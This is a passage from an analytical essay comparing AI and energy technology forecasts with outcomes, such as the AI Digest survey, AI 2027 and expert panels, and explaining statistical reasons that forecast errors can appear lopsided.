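In the same tournament, these superforecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50, a log error of −0.51. The specialists expected $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and the specialists 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. As with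 solar and nuclear power, the direction of the error depended more on the technology than on who made the forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI questions, but it did well overall because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

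In 2025 no AI system solved the olympiad's sixth problem, usually the hardest. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem that year. In July several systems got perfect scores.

### A survey that got the benchmarks about right

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025. According to an analysis Epoch AI published with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 421 people took part. Most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The participants were a self-selected group with unusually high expectations.

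| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

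A RE-Bench score of 1 represents the performance of human experts. The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3 model. Those results came out shortly after the survey opened, so some participants answered before seeing the FrontierMath score jump from 2% to 24%.

Scores rose more than predicted on four of the five benchmarks, but the differences on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were negligible. The clearest miss was on Cybench, where the score rose by 47 points instead of the predicted 27. Epoch AI suggests that some participants failed to extend existing trends, while others thought companies would hesitate to publish results that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose by about 9 points instead of the predicted 16. Participants may have predicted a score too close to the maximum, since all the models Epoch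 AI had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Participants gave a 60% chance of an increase for computer security, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework. Participants had expected 1.55 increases on average, so three is a mild surprise at most. They were furthest off on weapons, where many doubted that models would give much help to people without expert knowledge.

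### Panels that expected less

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median specialist expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. The best score for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%, so the specialists' median forecast for that year was too low.

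The size of the error is much less certain than its direction. According to a comment on the institute's post, the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the top four models had solved one problem each and three in total. A system that could solve a third of all such problems would often score anywhere from 20% to 47% on a sample of 15. Even so, the specialists' median forecast for 2026 amounts to about two solved problems, compared with GPT-5.2's five.

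The panel came closer on the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. The horizon is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that a system completes 80% of the time. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among specialists, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours.

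That was already higher than the public's median forecast, and the specialists' median would also be too low if any system beat that record by about 18 minutes by December. Because the record can only rise, the public's forecast will remain too low, and later measurements could show that the remaining forecasts were too low as well. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so some participants may have answered after seeing the new result.

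### Forecasters who expected a great deal

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, in which AI automates its own development and becomes far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the eight and a half months left in 2025 after publication brought about five and a half months of the predicted progress, so the real world ended the year roughly three months behind the scenario.

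The figure depends on how the authors weighted the predictions. They averaged over categories, such as computing power and revenue, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The average of the individual predictions would have given a pace of 75%, and the median 84%. They later revised their estimate towards 75%. On any of these figures, the scenario was too fast, but not by much for a forecast that most people in the field considered extreme.

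Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far slower than the scenario predicted. The score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research were also behind, though the graders at Second Thoughts explain in a reply that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of how large the effect was to begin with. For METR's 80% time horizon, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical version of the forecasting model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the originally published curve, which contained an error.

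Staff at the AI Futures Project also took part in the AI Digest survey. Three who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did worst, relative to other participants, on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress.

Some public claims about 2025 were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and rates it mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize. None did in 2025. One failed prediction at 60% is weak evidence of over-optimism. Like most of the predictions about cultured meat, such claims could be wrong only by predicting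 progress that was too fast.

Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, has erred in both directions within two years. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in 2025 but greatly underestimated revenue. For 2026 she chose ten specific tasks, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the first five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the rest. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimates that AI was reaching milestones like these 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

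That estimate is partly Cotra's impression. If her probabilities were right, AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By 13 August, with around 60% of the time gone, it had clearly completed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest olympiad problem. It had arguably completed two more, one of them in mathematics, where AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. AI had not organized a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra was unsure whether it could organize a child's birthday party. The count is therefore at most a little ahead of her forecast, although she based her estimate on more than the count. She also used two AI models to help with the scoring.

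Progress in mathematics suggests that Grace's first survey under-predicted by much more. In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that by 2066 AI would prove new theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals. If the proofs of 2026 qualify, that date was 40 years too late. The survey's forecasts looked balanced in 2023, before this milestone could be counted. But its other distant milestones, such as writing a best-selling novel, may still arrive later than forecast.

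### Test scores against real-world use

The 2023 Metaculus results gave some support to the view that AI advances quickly on tests and slowly outside them. In 2025, however, AI companies' revenue, an important measure outside those tests, exceeded forecasts. Participants in the AI Digest survey expected the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year. It reached $30.4 billion, a log error of +0.64.

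About half of that error may come from an outdated starting figure. The survey put revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI, while Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $21.8 billion, which reduces the log error to +0.33. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold, faster than people expected.

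*AI 2027* also slightly underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. But its forecast of the company's valuation was too fast. It predicted $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI didn't reach that until October.

Like the deployment of solar panels, revenue is only an indirect sign of technological progress. Better models probably explain much of the growth, but revenue also depends on prices, marketing and available computing power.

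Participants in the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%. This mistake was about public opinion, so it does not show that they over-predicted technological progress.

The table brings the AI forecasts together. The last column states whether they predicted too little or too much.

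| Forecasters | Made in | Measure | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, Grace's survey | 2016 | 32 milestones | 6 early, 6 late or overdue by 2023 | Mixed |
| Researchers, Grace's survey | 2022 | Same milestones | 9 early, including 3 before the survey | Under-prediction |
| Metaculus users | By 2021 | 16 numerical questions | 8 faster or less safe, 8 slower or safer | Even |
| Metaculus users, commissioned questions | From 2019 | Benchmarks | Above forecast | Under-prediction |
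| Metaculus users, commissioned questions | From 2019 | Computing power, publications | Below forecast | Over-prediction |
| Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | 4 benchmarks in 2022 | 3 above forecast, 1 below | Mostly under-prediction |
| Steinhardt | 2022 | 2 benchmarks in 2023 | 41st and 66th percentiles | Mixed, small |
| Tournament specialists | 2022 | 3 benchmarks, olympiad | Gave outcomes 24.6% on average | Under-prediction |
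| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 3 benchmarks, olympiad | Gave outcomes 9.7% on average | Under-prediction |
| AI Digest participants | 2024–25 | 5 benchmarks | 2 clearly above, 1 below, 2 about right | Slight under-prediction |
| AI Digest participants | 2024–25 | Revenue | $30.4 billion against $16 billion | Under-prediction |
| AI Digest participants | 2024–25 | Public concern | 0.6% against 2% | Over-prediction |
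| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 15 quantities | About 65% of predicted pace, later revised towards 75% | Over-prediction |
| Expert panel, specialists | 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro | At least 33% against 14% | Under-prediction |
| Expert panel, specialists | 2026 | METR 80% horizon | 3.1 hours by May against 3.4 by December | Still open |
| Cotra | 2026 | 10 tasks | 2 to 4 done by August, about 5 expected by December | Slight under-prediction so far |

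Accuracy depended heavily on who made the forecast. For roughly the same period, *AI 2027* predicted too much progress, the AI Digest's participants were about right on benchmarks, and the median specialist on the expert panel predicted too little. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were further off than specialists. It is therefore fair to say that most broad panels of forecasters predicted too little progress, but this is not true of the people who expected the fastest progress.

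The sixteen rows are also not sixteen independent tests. MATH and MMLU appear in three sets of forecasts, and SWE-bench Verified in two. The under-predictions on mathematics benchmarks from 2021 and 2022 largely reflect a single mistake about how quickly language models would learn to reason through problems.

### Changing dates for general AI

None of these results directly tests the forecasts that get the most attention, which are about when AI will match or surpass people at most work. When forecasters move such a date, the change can't be counted as a forecasting error, because nobody knows the true date yet.

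Forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than those in Grace's 2016 survey, which a different team ran. Between Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date for the median milestone shifted later by three years, while the dates for proving publishable theorems and matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, shifted earlier by 29 and 24 years. During 2025 the *AI 2027* team moved its dates for advanced AI later.

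Alexander suggests that many researchers give whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when someone asks. If they answer "six years" in every survey, their forecast will seem accurate if AI reaches the milestone six years after the first survey, and far too slow if AI reaches it just after the second. The wording of a question can also affect forecasts more than any news does. In the 2016 survey, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked when all occupations would be automated, which she considered the same question, the median was 2138.

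Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, specialists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who answered both times raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.20 levels on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. A single increase is much weaker evidence of bias than the IEA's repeated upward revisions for solar power. The median specialist sees an 80% chance that AI will be better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100. If that happens, the specialists' median date for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

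One early test will come in 2030, the deadline for a 2022 tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists at 9%. Until such questions resolve, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that people can give more weight to forecasters who do well. The 2022 tournament's results give some reason to doubt this approach, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

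## How can the way forecasts are made and scored create an asymmetry?

A record of forecasts can be heavily skewed in one direction even if technologies progress steadily and forecasters know the true odds. The skew can come from the purpose of the forecasts, the units used to measure errors, the date of grading, the choice of cases or the statistical method. Some of these favour under-prediction and others over-prediction, and most leave evidence that an analyst can look for.

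### When one kind of error costs more

Suppose a government agency forecasts how far a technology will advance so that it can prepare. Each unit of progress that it fails to foresee costs 3, and each unit that it prepares for in vain costs 1. Raising the forecast slightly saves money at a rate of 3 if the outcome turns out higher, and wastes money at a rate of 1 if the outcome turns out lower. The agency should therefore keep raising the forecast until

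3 × chance of a higher outcome = 1 × chance of a lower outcome.

Suppose each unit of under-predicted progress does an agency three times as much harm as each unit of over-predicted progress. The agency's best forecast is then the 75th percentile of possible progress, which has a 75% chance of being too high. For example, suppose the fall in the natural log of a battery's cost over ten years is normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the battery costs $100 today, the median forecast is $37, but the agency's best forecast is $26. Three quarters of such forecasts will over-predict progress, although the agency has made no mistake. If over-predicting were the more harmful error by the same ratio, three quarters would under-predict progress.

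The economist Clive Granger suggested in 1969 that a forecaster could add a constant to an ordinary forecast when overestimates and underestimates of the same size are not equally harmful. He proved that under fairly general conditions the constant can be zero when they are equally harmful. In the battery example, the constant is 0.34.

Splitting the errors at their median removes the effect of a constant shift. But Granger called his constant useful rather than optimal, and an agency that follows its costs exactly will add more to a forecast when it is less certain. For normal errors, the best addition is 0.67 standard deviations. If a record has equal numbers of forecasts with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6, these additions give its errors a skewness of about −0.6, meaning a longer tail of over-predictions. Subtracting one median from all the errors does not remove this skewness, but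 it disappears if the analyst first divides each error by its own standard deviation.

The usual measures of accuracy penalize such an agency. Forecasting the 75th percentile instead of the median lowers its expected cost by 20% but raises its average absolute error by 22%. *Forecast Evaluations*, a working paper, therefore recommends scoring a forecast with the same costs the forecaster had in mind.

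Those costs are often unknown. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, work backwards from a series of forecasts to the costs that would make them rational. If costs are proportional to the size of the miss, the share of outcomes below the forecast gives an estimate of how costly under-predictions are relative to over-predictions. For example, if 30 of 40 outcomes fell below the forecast, the forecaster would have been rational if they thought under-predictions were three times as costly as over-predictions. The estimate is rough, because even with 40 independent outcomes the plausible ratios run from about 1.6 to 7.6.

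A forecaster who is simply too optimistic could produce the same 30 shortfalls. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), by the same three economists, shows that standard tests of rationality can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers overprediction and underprediction unequally bad. Comparing subgroups can help tell them apart. If the agency aims at the 75th percentile, about 75% of outcomes should fall short of its forecasts in every group it could have identified beforehand, such as short and long horizons or solar and nuclear power. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted too little progress in AI and too much in hydrogen and carbon removal, so a single weighting of overprediction and underprediction cannot explain their errors.

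### Targets, promises and premises

Some numbers in a collection of forecasts were never meant as best guesses. A manager who wants to push a team may set a target that it has a one-in-five chance of reaching. If those odds are right, the team will miss four such targets out of five, and anyone who counts the targets as forecasts will find four over-predictions for every under-prediction. Asking the manager how likely the team is to reach the target would separate the target from the forecast.

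Companies raising money have a reason to announce early dates, and the cultured-meat tally is consistent with their doing so. But honest companies could produce the same pattern. Suppose ten firms estimate how long a product will take, and investors back the firm with the shortest estimate. The estimates are right on average in natural logarithms, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The shortest of ten such estimates lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the truth, so if the product will really take ten years, the winning firm typically announces about 5.4. The ten estimates together are unbiased, and the bias arises only because investors select the shortest, an effect auction theorists call the winner's curse.

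Official scenarios also include some assumptions fixed in advance. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) assumes unchanged laws in its *Annual Energy Outlook*, and the *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* says this "virtually guarantees that the forecasts will be in error". Unlike the exclusion of breakthroughs, this assumption can cause errors in either direction. A new subsidy makes solar power grow faster than in the scenario, while a new safety rule can make nuclear power more expensive.

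In a later review, the EIA also lists technological breakthroughs and changes in particular industries among the causes of large misses. Editions from 1998 to 2017 projected that the United States would remain a net importer of natural gas through 2017, the year it became a net exporter. Counting each edition separately would give about twenty errors in one direction, but they all concern a single development. Grading forecasts only for the years in which a premise held would show how good the analysts' judgement was.

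### Score points

The specialists' forecast of a 14% top score on LiveCodeBench Pro could have been too low by up to 86 points but too high by at most 14. If a system had already scored 10%, the forecast could have been too high by at most 4 points, because the best score on record cannot fall.

Log odds give a fairer comparison. A score's odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved, so a score of 14% has odds of about 0.16. The table shows what happens when the odds turn out to be five times the forecast or a fifth of it.

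| Forecast score | Odds five times as high | Odds a fifth as high |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 45% (+31 points) | 3% (−11 points) |
| 50% | 83% (+33 points) | 17% (−33 points) |
| 90% | 98% (+8 points) | 64% (−26 points) |

In points, forecasts of low scores therefore tend to miss by more when they are too low than when they are too high. The pattern reverses near the top of the scale. If an asymmetry comes from the scale, it should change direction between new benchmarks and nearly solved ones, and it should shrink when the analyst recomputes the errors in log odds. Scores of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, so the analyst has to adjust them first.

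GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, against a forecast of 14%. This is still a large miss when measured in odds, because the odds at 33% are three times those at 14%. A forecast of 14% left room for the result to be 19 points higher, but that room does not explain why the forecast was too low.

### Years until arrival

Arrival dates are lopsided even when the underlying costs are not. Let a technology's log cost fall by μ a year on average, with random fluctuations whose yearly standard deviation is σ. Let T be the time at which the total fall first reaches a. If the cost changes continuously, the chance that this has happened by time t is

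P(T ≤ t) = Φ((μt − a)/(σ√t)) + exp(2μa/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + a)/(σ√t)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The first term is the chance that the fall exceeds a at time t. The second adds the histories in which the fall reached a earlier but the cost has since risen again.

The second term comes from a reflection argument. Reflecting the part of a path after it first touches a gives another possible path. Without a trend, the two paths are equally likely, so a path that touches a is as likely to end above it as below it, and the two terms are equal. The exponential factor corrects for the trend.

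Differentiating the formula gives the density of the inverse Gaussian distribution,

f(t) = √(λ/(2πt³)) × exp(−λ(t − m)²/(2m²t)), with m = a/μ and λ = a²/σ².

Its mean is m, its variance is m³/λ and its skewness is 3√(m/λ).

With a trend of 0.10 a year, a volatility of 0.15 and an improvement of one log unit, which cuts the cost by 63%, m is 10 and λ is 44.4. The mean waiting time is 10 years, the standard deviation is √22.5 = 4.7 years and the skewness is 1.4. The median is 9.0 years. After 9.0 years, there is a 41% chance that the cost is below the mark and a 9% chance that it reached the mark but has since risen above it.

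One technology in ten arrives within about 5.0 years and one in ten takes more than 16.2, so the late tail around a median forecast of nine years is nearly twice as long as the early one. Large errors measured in years will therefore mostly be over-predictions of progress, even though the shocks to the cost are symmetric. Taking the logarithm of the waiting time removes nearly all of this asymmetry, since 5.0 years is then 0.58 below the median and 16.2 years is 0.59 above it.

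A forecaster who just divides the distance by the speed will predict the mean arrival time of ten years, but the technology will arrive sooner 59% of the time.

Uncertainty about the trend also makes a long delay more plausible than an equally large early arrival. Suppose a technology requires a total decline of 1, and yearly declines of 0.05 and 0.15 are equally plausible. It would take about 20 years at the slower rate and 6.7 at the faster one, compared with 10 at the average rate.

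### Grading before the dates have passed

Suppose forecasters give each of six milestones a median date of 2030, and the milestones arrive in 2026, 2027, 2029, 2031, 2034 and 2038. Half arrive early and half late, but how the forecasts score depends on when they are graded.

| Graded at the end of | Early | Late | Overdue | Not yet due | Average error of those that have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
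| 2028 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +3.5 years |
| 2032 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +1.8 years |
| 2040 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 years |

In 2028, every milestone that has arrived is an under-prediction, because a milestone can't be late before its predicted date. Alexander's count of nine early milestones and no late ones in Grace's 2022 survey comes from this stage. The distortion persists in 2032, after all six dates have passed. The two overdue milestones are already at least two years late, but the average leaves them out because nobody knows how late they will be.

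Waiting until 2040 solves the problem but is rarely practical. If the forecasters gave probabilities, an analyst can grade them in 2028 without bias. For example, a 30% chance for each of the six milestones by then implies 1.8 arrivals, which is close to the two that occurred. Overdue milestones can be handled with survival analysis, a method from medical statistics. In a trial, it counts patients who are still alive at the end as having lived at least that long, instead of leaving them out. An overdue milestone can likewise be counted as taking at least as long as it has so far.

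The same distortion affects questions with a deadline. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. A 2028 tally of only the resolved questions will therefore include too many events that happened. Forecasts of the year's best benchmark score have the same problem, because a system can beat the forecast in March, but nobody can be sure that none will until the year ends.

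### Which forecasts reach the record

Suppose forecasters predict too little progress for 50 technologies and too much for another 50. Successful technologies attract more historians, so someone later checks the forecasts for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The resulting record has 40 under-predictions and 10 over-predictions, even though the original forecasts were balanced. Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies without significant improvement, which could have a similar effect on hindcasts.

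Selection can also happen before the outcomes are known, and then the direction of the bias is harder to guess. A question writer may choose the benchmark that has improved fastest in the past year. Part of that improvement was probably luck, so anyone who extends the trend will tend to predict too much. But if a writer chooses a test because every current system fails it, rapid gains may be about to begin, and forecasts based on past scores may predict too little. Choosing questions by a rule would help, for example by including every benchmark a given conference accepted in one year. For old forecasts, the nearest equivalent is to grade everything one source published.

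People who volunteer forecasts also differ from those who don't. If experts' expectations follow a normal curve centred on the right answer but only the more optimistic half reply, the average reply is 0.8 standard deviations too high. A survey organizer could estimate the effect by paying a random sample of non-respondents to answer.

Self-selection doesn't always make forecasts too high. The AI Digest's volunteers had unusually high expectations, but their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were about right. Either enthusiasm affected their long-range views more than their one-year forecasts, or less enthusiastic people would have predicted too little.

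### Ceilings fitted too early

The number of people who use a new technology often follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling-off near a ceiling. The most common formula is the logistic curve,

Q(t) = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Forecasters fit these three numbers to past data and read the future off the curve.

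Early data contain very little information about the ceiling. In the logistic formula, the growth rate is k times the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. If k is 0.30, the growth rate falls only from 0.297 to 0.285 a year as adoption rises from 1% to 5% of the ceiling. Ordinary fluctuations can easily hide a change that small.

Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), shows that S-curves fitted to early data tend to underestimate the ceiling. He simulated 10,000 adoption histories of 50 yearly observations, with k at 0.3 and random disturbances of 0.1 in the log odds of adoption. When the data ended at 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was about 0.4 times the true one, and half of the estimates lay between 0.20 and 0.55 times it. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

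The fitted curves also reached their halfway point too soon. At 5% adoption, the median estimate put that point seven years away, when it was actually ten. The typical forecast stayed close to the truth until adoption reached about 20% of the ceiling, then levelled off while the real curve kept rising. This mechanism therefore makes long-range forecasts of deployment too low.

A different fitting method, which minimizes squared errors in adoption itself, gave a median ceiling of about 0.7 times the true ceiling. But half of its estimates lay between 0.2 and 20 times the true ceiling, and a few enormous ones made the average forecast far too high. The same fits therefore predict too little progress if a forecaster reports the median and too much if she reports the mean.

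Wagenvoort found a similar bias with the asymmetric Gompertz curve, though it faded before adoption reached 20%. When he made the disturbances small and proportional to adoption, the fitted ceilings were almost unbiased. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports a similar problem in real data on how products spread, where fitted ceilings are often close to the number of adopters at the last observation, wherever the data end.

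A simple test for bias is to refit the curve each year as new data arrive. The estimated ceiling will keep rising if the method is biased, but should move both up and down if the method is sound.

Wagenvoort also proposes a correction. He simulates new histories using the fitted growth rate and disturbances, which are nearly unbiased, and measures how far the ceilings fitted to those histories fall below the known ceiling. He then scales up the original estimate accordingly. In his simulations, this brought the median estimated ceiling at 5% adoption close to the true value.

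For solar power, the corrected curve reaches about 9,000 gigawatts in 2030. Getting there from the 2,800 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would require adding about 1,250 gigawatts a year, double the 2025 rate, so the correction may overshoot. He reports that the method works less well when disturbances in the data are large, and those in the solar data are about five times those in his main simulation.

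He proposes the bias as a statistical explanation of Amara's law, since the fitted curves slightly overestimate adoption at first and underestimate it later. The later underestimate is much better established than the early overestimate, because the upward bias in the growth rate was very small in his simulations. His results concern adoption, so they cannot explain why modellers underestimated the fall in the cost of solar systems, except where a model derives cost from deployment.

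### Ranges that are too narrow

If a forecaster states a range that is too narrow, an ordinary miss can look extraordinary. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, examined this for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the American economy. Using a normal distribution gave badly wrong estimates of how often extreme outcomes occurred. A triangular distribution was even less accurate, because it assigns zero probability to anything beyond its endpoints.

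Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, sets out the method. Each projection in the *Annual Energy Outlook* had a reference value, a low value and a high value. He assumed that forecasters meant the range from low to high to contain the outcome 68% of the time, so that half its width corresponds to one standard deviation. If the reference value was not in the middle, he used only the part of the range on the side where the outcome fell:

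x = (outcome − reference)/(high − reference) for an outcome above the reference,

x = (outcome − reference)/(reference − low) for an outcome below it.

He applied this to projections for 1990 from three editions. He had to exclude sectors whose low and high values were the same, because they had no range.

| Edition | Sectors with a range | Removed because x exceeded 100 | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
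| 1983 | 182 | 47 | 135 |
| 1985 | 185 | 50 | 135 |
| 1987 | 177 | 47 | 130 |

The remaining errors were roughly symmetric around zero, with no general tendency to project too much or too little energy. The 1987 edition had somewhat smaller errors than the 1983 edition, but its ranges were also narrower, so errors that were large relative to the range were about as common. By this measure, projections for broad sectors of the economy were no more reliable than those for individual sectors.

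Shlyakhter took the lack of a pattern as a sign that the forecasts were generally independent. That conclusion seems too strong, because all the forecasts concern the same economy in the same year. The symmetry is also weak evidence about technological progress, since using more coal than projected is not a technological advance.

The cases he removed are a bigger problem. He left them out because uncertainty in the model's inputs apparently could not explain them. The errors were not necessarily large. For example, with a reference value of 10 and a high value of 10.01, an outcome of 11.1 gives an x of 110, although the projection was only 10% below the outcome. But the removed cases make up about a quarter of each edition, and he does not give their signs. The symmetry therefore applies only to the cases he kept, which exclude the most extreme part of the tail.

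To explain the tails that remained, Shlyakhter assumed that every error is normal but that forecasters misjudge its width. Let the true standard deviation be t times the stated one, where t varies from forecast to forecast with density f(t). Averaging over t gives

p(x) = ∫ f(t) × (1/(t√(2π))) × exp(−x²/(2t²)) dt.

If t is always 1, this is the ordinary normal curve. Suppose instead that large values of t become rarer in proportion to exp(−t²/(2u²)), where u measures how badly forecasters misjudge the width. A large error then requires either an unlikely draw from a modest width or an ordinary draw from an unusually large width. The combined exponent is

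−x²/(2t²) − t²/(2u²).

The exponent is greatest when t² = u|x|, where it equals −|x|/u. Far from the centre, p(x) therefore falls roughly as exp(−|x|/u), which means that normal errors produce an exponential tail when their width is misjudged.

In the full model, t is never below 1 because Shlyakhter assumed that experts are overconfident. He found that u was about 1 for measurements of physical constants, 3 for United Nations population projections and 3.4 for the energy projections. With u at 3.4, about 35% of outcomes should lie more than three stated standard deviations from the reference value, compared with 0.3% under a normal curve with the stated width.

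The model still cannot account for the removed quarter, because under it values of x beyond 100 would almost never occur. Shlyakhter thought the Lévy stable distributions, which have much heavier tails, were more promising. They arise when a forecast combines errors of many different scales, where larger errors are rarer but have no upper limit.

The model thickens both tails equally, but real ranges may be too narrow on only one side. For example, a forecaster may expect a battery to cost $100, with a low of $90 and a high of $130. Outcomes of $80 and $125 both miss the forecast by a factor of 1.25. But when each error is divided by the range on its own side, on a log scale, the $80 outcome scores 2.1 and the $125 outcome scores 0.85. Plotting the errors before and after this scaling would show whether the asymmetry comes from the outcomes or from the ranges.

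A small bias also explains less of an asymmetry when errors have exponential tails. With u at 3, shifting every forecast by half a stated standard deviation makes large under-predictions only about 1.4 times as common as over-predictions of the same size, however large the errors are. With normal errors, the same shift makes the ratio 20 already at three standard deviations. If the errors have exponential tails and one tail is many times thicker than the other, slight general caution among forecasters is not enough to explain the difference.

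## Does a long tail of under-predictions mean a risk of sudden progress?

A long tail of under-predictions is weak evidence that technologies make sudden leaps, because a forecast can miss by a large factor even when progress is steady. Changes between successive measurements are better evidence. They show that leaps happen, though researchers have mostly looked for them where they expected to find them.

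The argument from past errors to a risk of sudden progress has three premises:

- Forecasts have under-predicted progress by far more, at the extremes, than they have over-predicted it.
- Errors that large occur mainly because technologies sometimes leap ahead of their trends.
- The causes of those leaps still exist, and the record shows roughly how common they are.

If these claims are true, more leaps will come, and anyone preparing for a dangerous technology should plan for it to arrive with little warning. This applies even if leaps are rare. If preparation takes ten years, a 2% chance of a leap within that time may deserve more attention than the most likely outcome. Showing that most forecasts were roughly right doesn't refute the argument, because it concerns only the extremes.

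Whether under-predictions have the longer tail depends on which set of forecasts is examined. The International Energy Agency's 2006 projection of solar capacity is already too low by a factor of 28. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Even where under-predictions do have the longer tail, it need not come from sudden progress.

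### How steady progress produces a large error

Suppose a forecaster expects the natural log of a technology's cost to fall by 0.10 a year, and it falls by 0.15 instead. After 20 years the error is 1.0, so the technology costs only 37% of the forecast. Yet the error grew by only 0.05 a year. If the yearly change typically fluctuates by 0.10, nobody watching from year to year would have noticed anything unusual.

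Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model shows how much of a long-range error arises this way. With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, 80 of the 100 units of expected squared error come from the misjudged trend and only 20 from later shocks. (A unit is K², where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks.)

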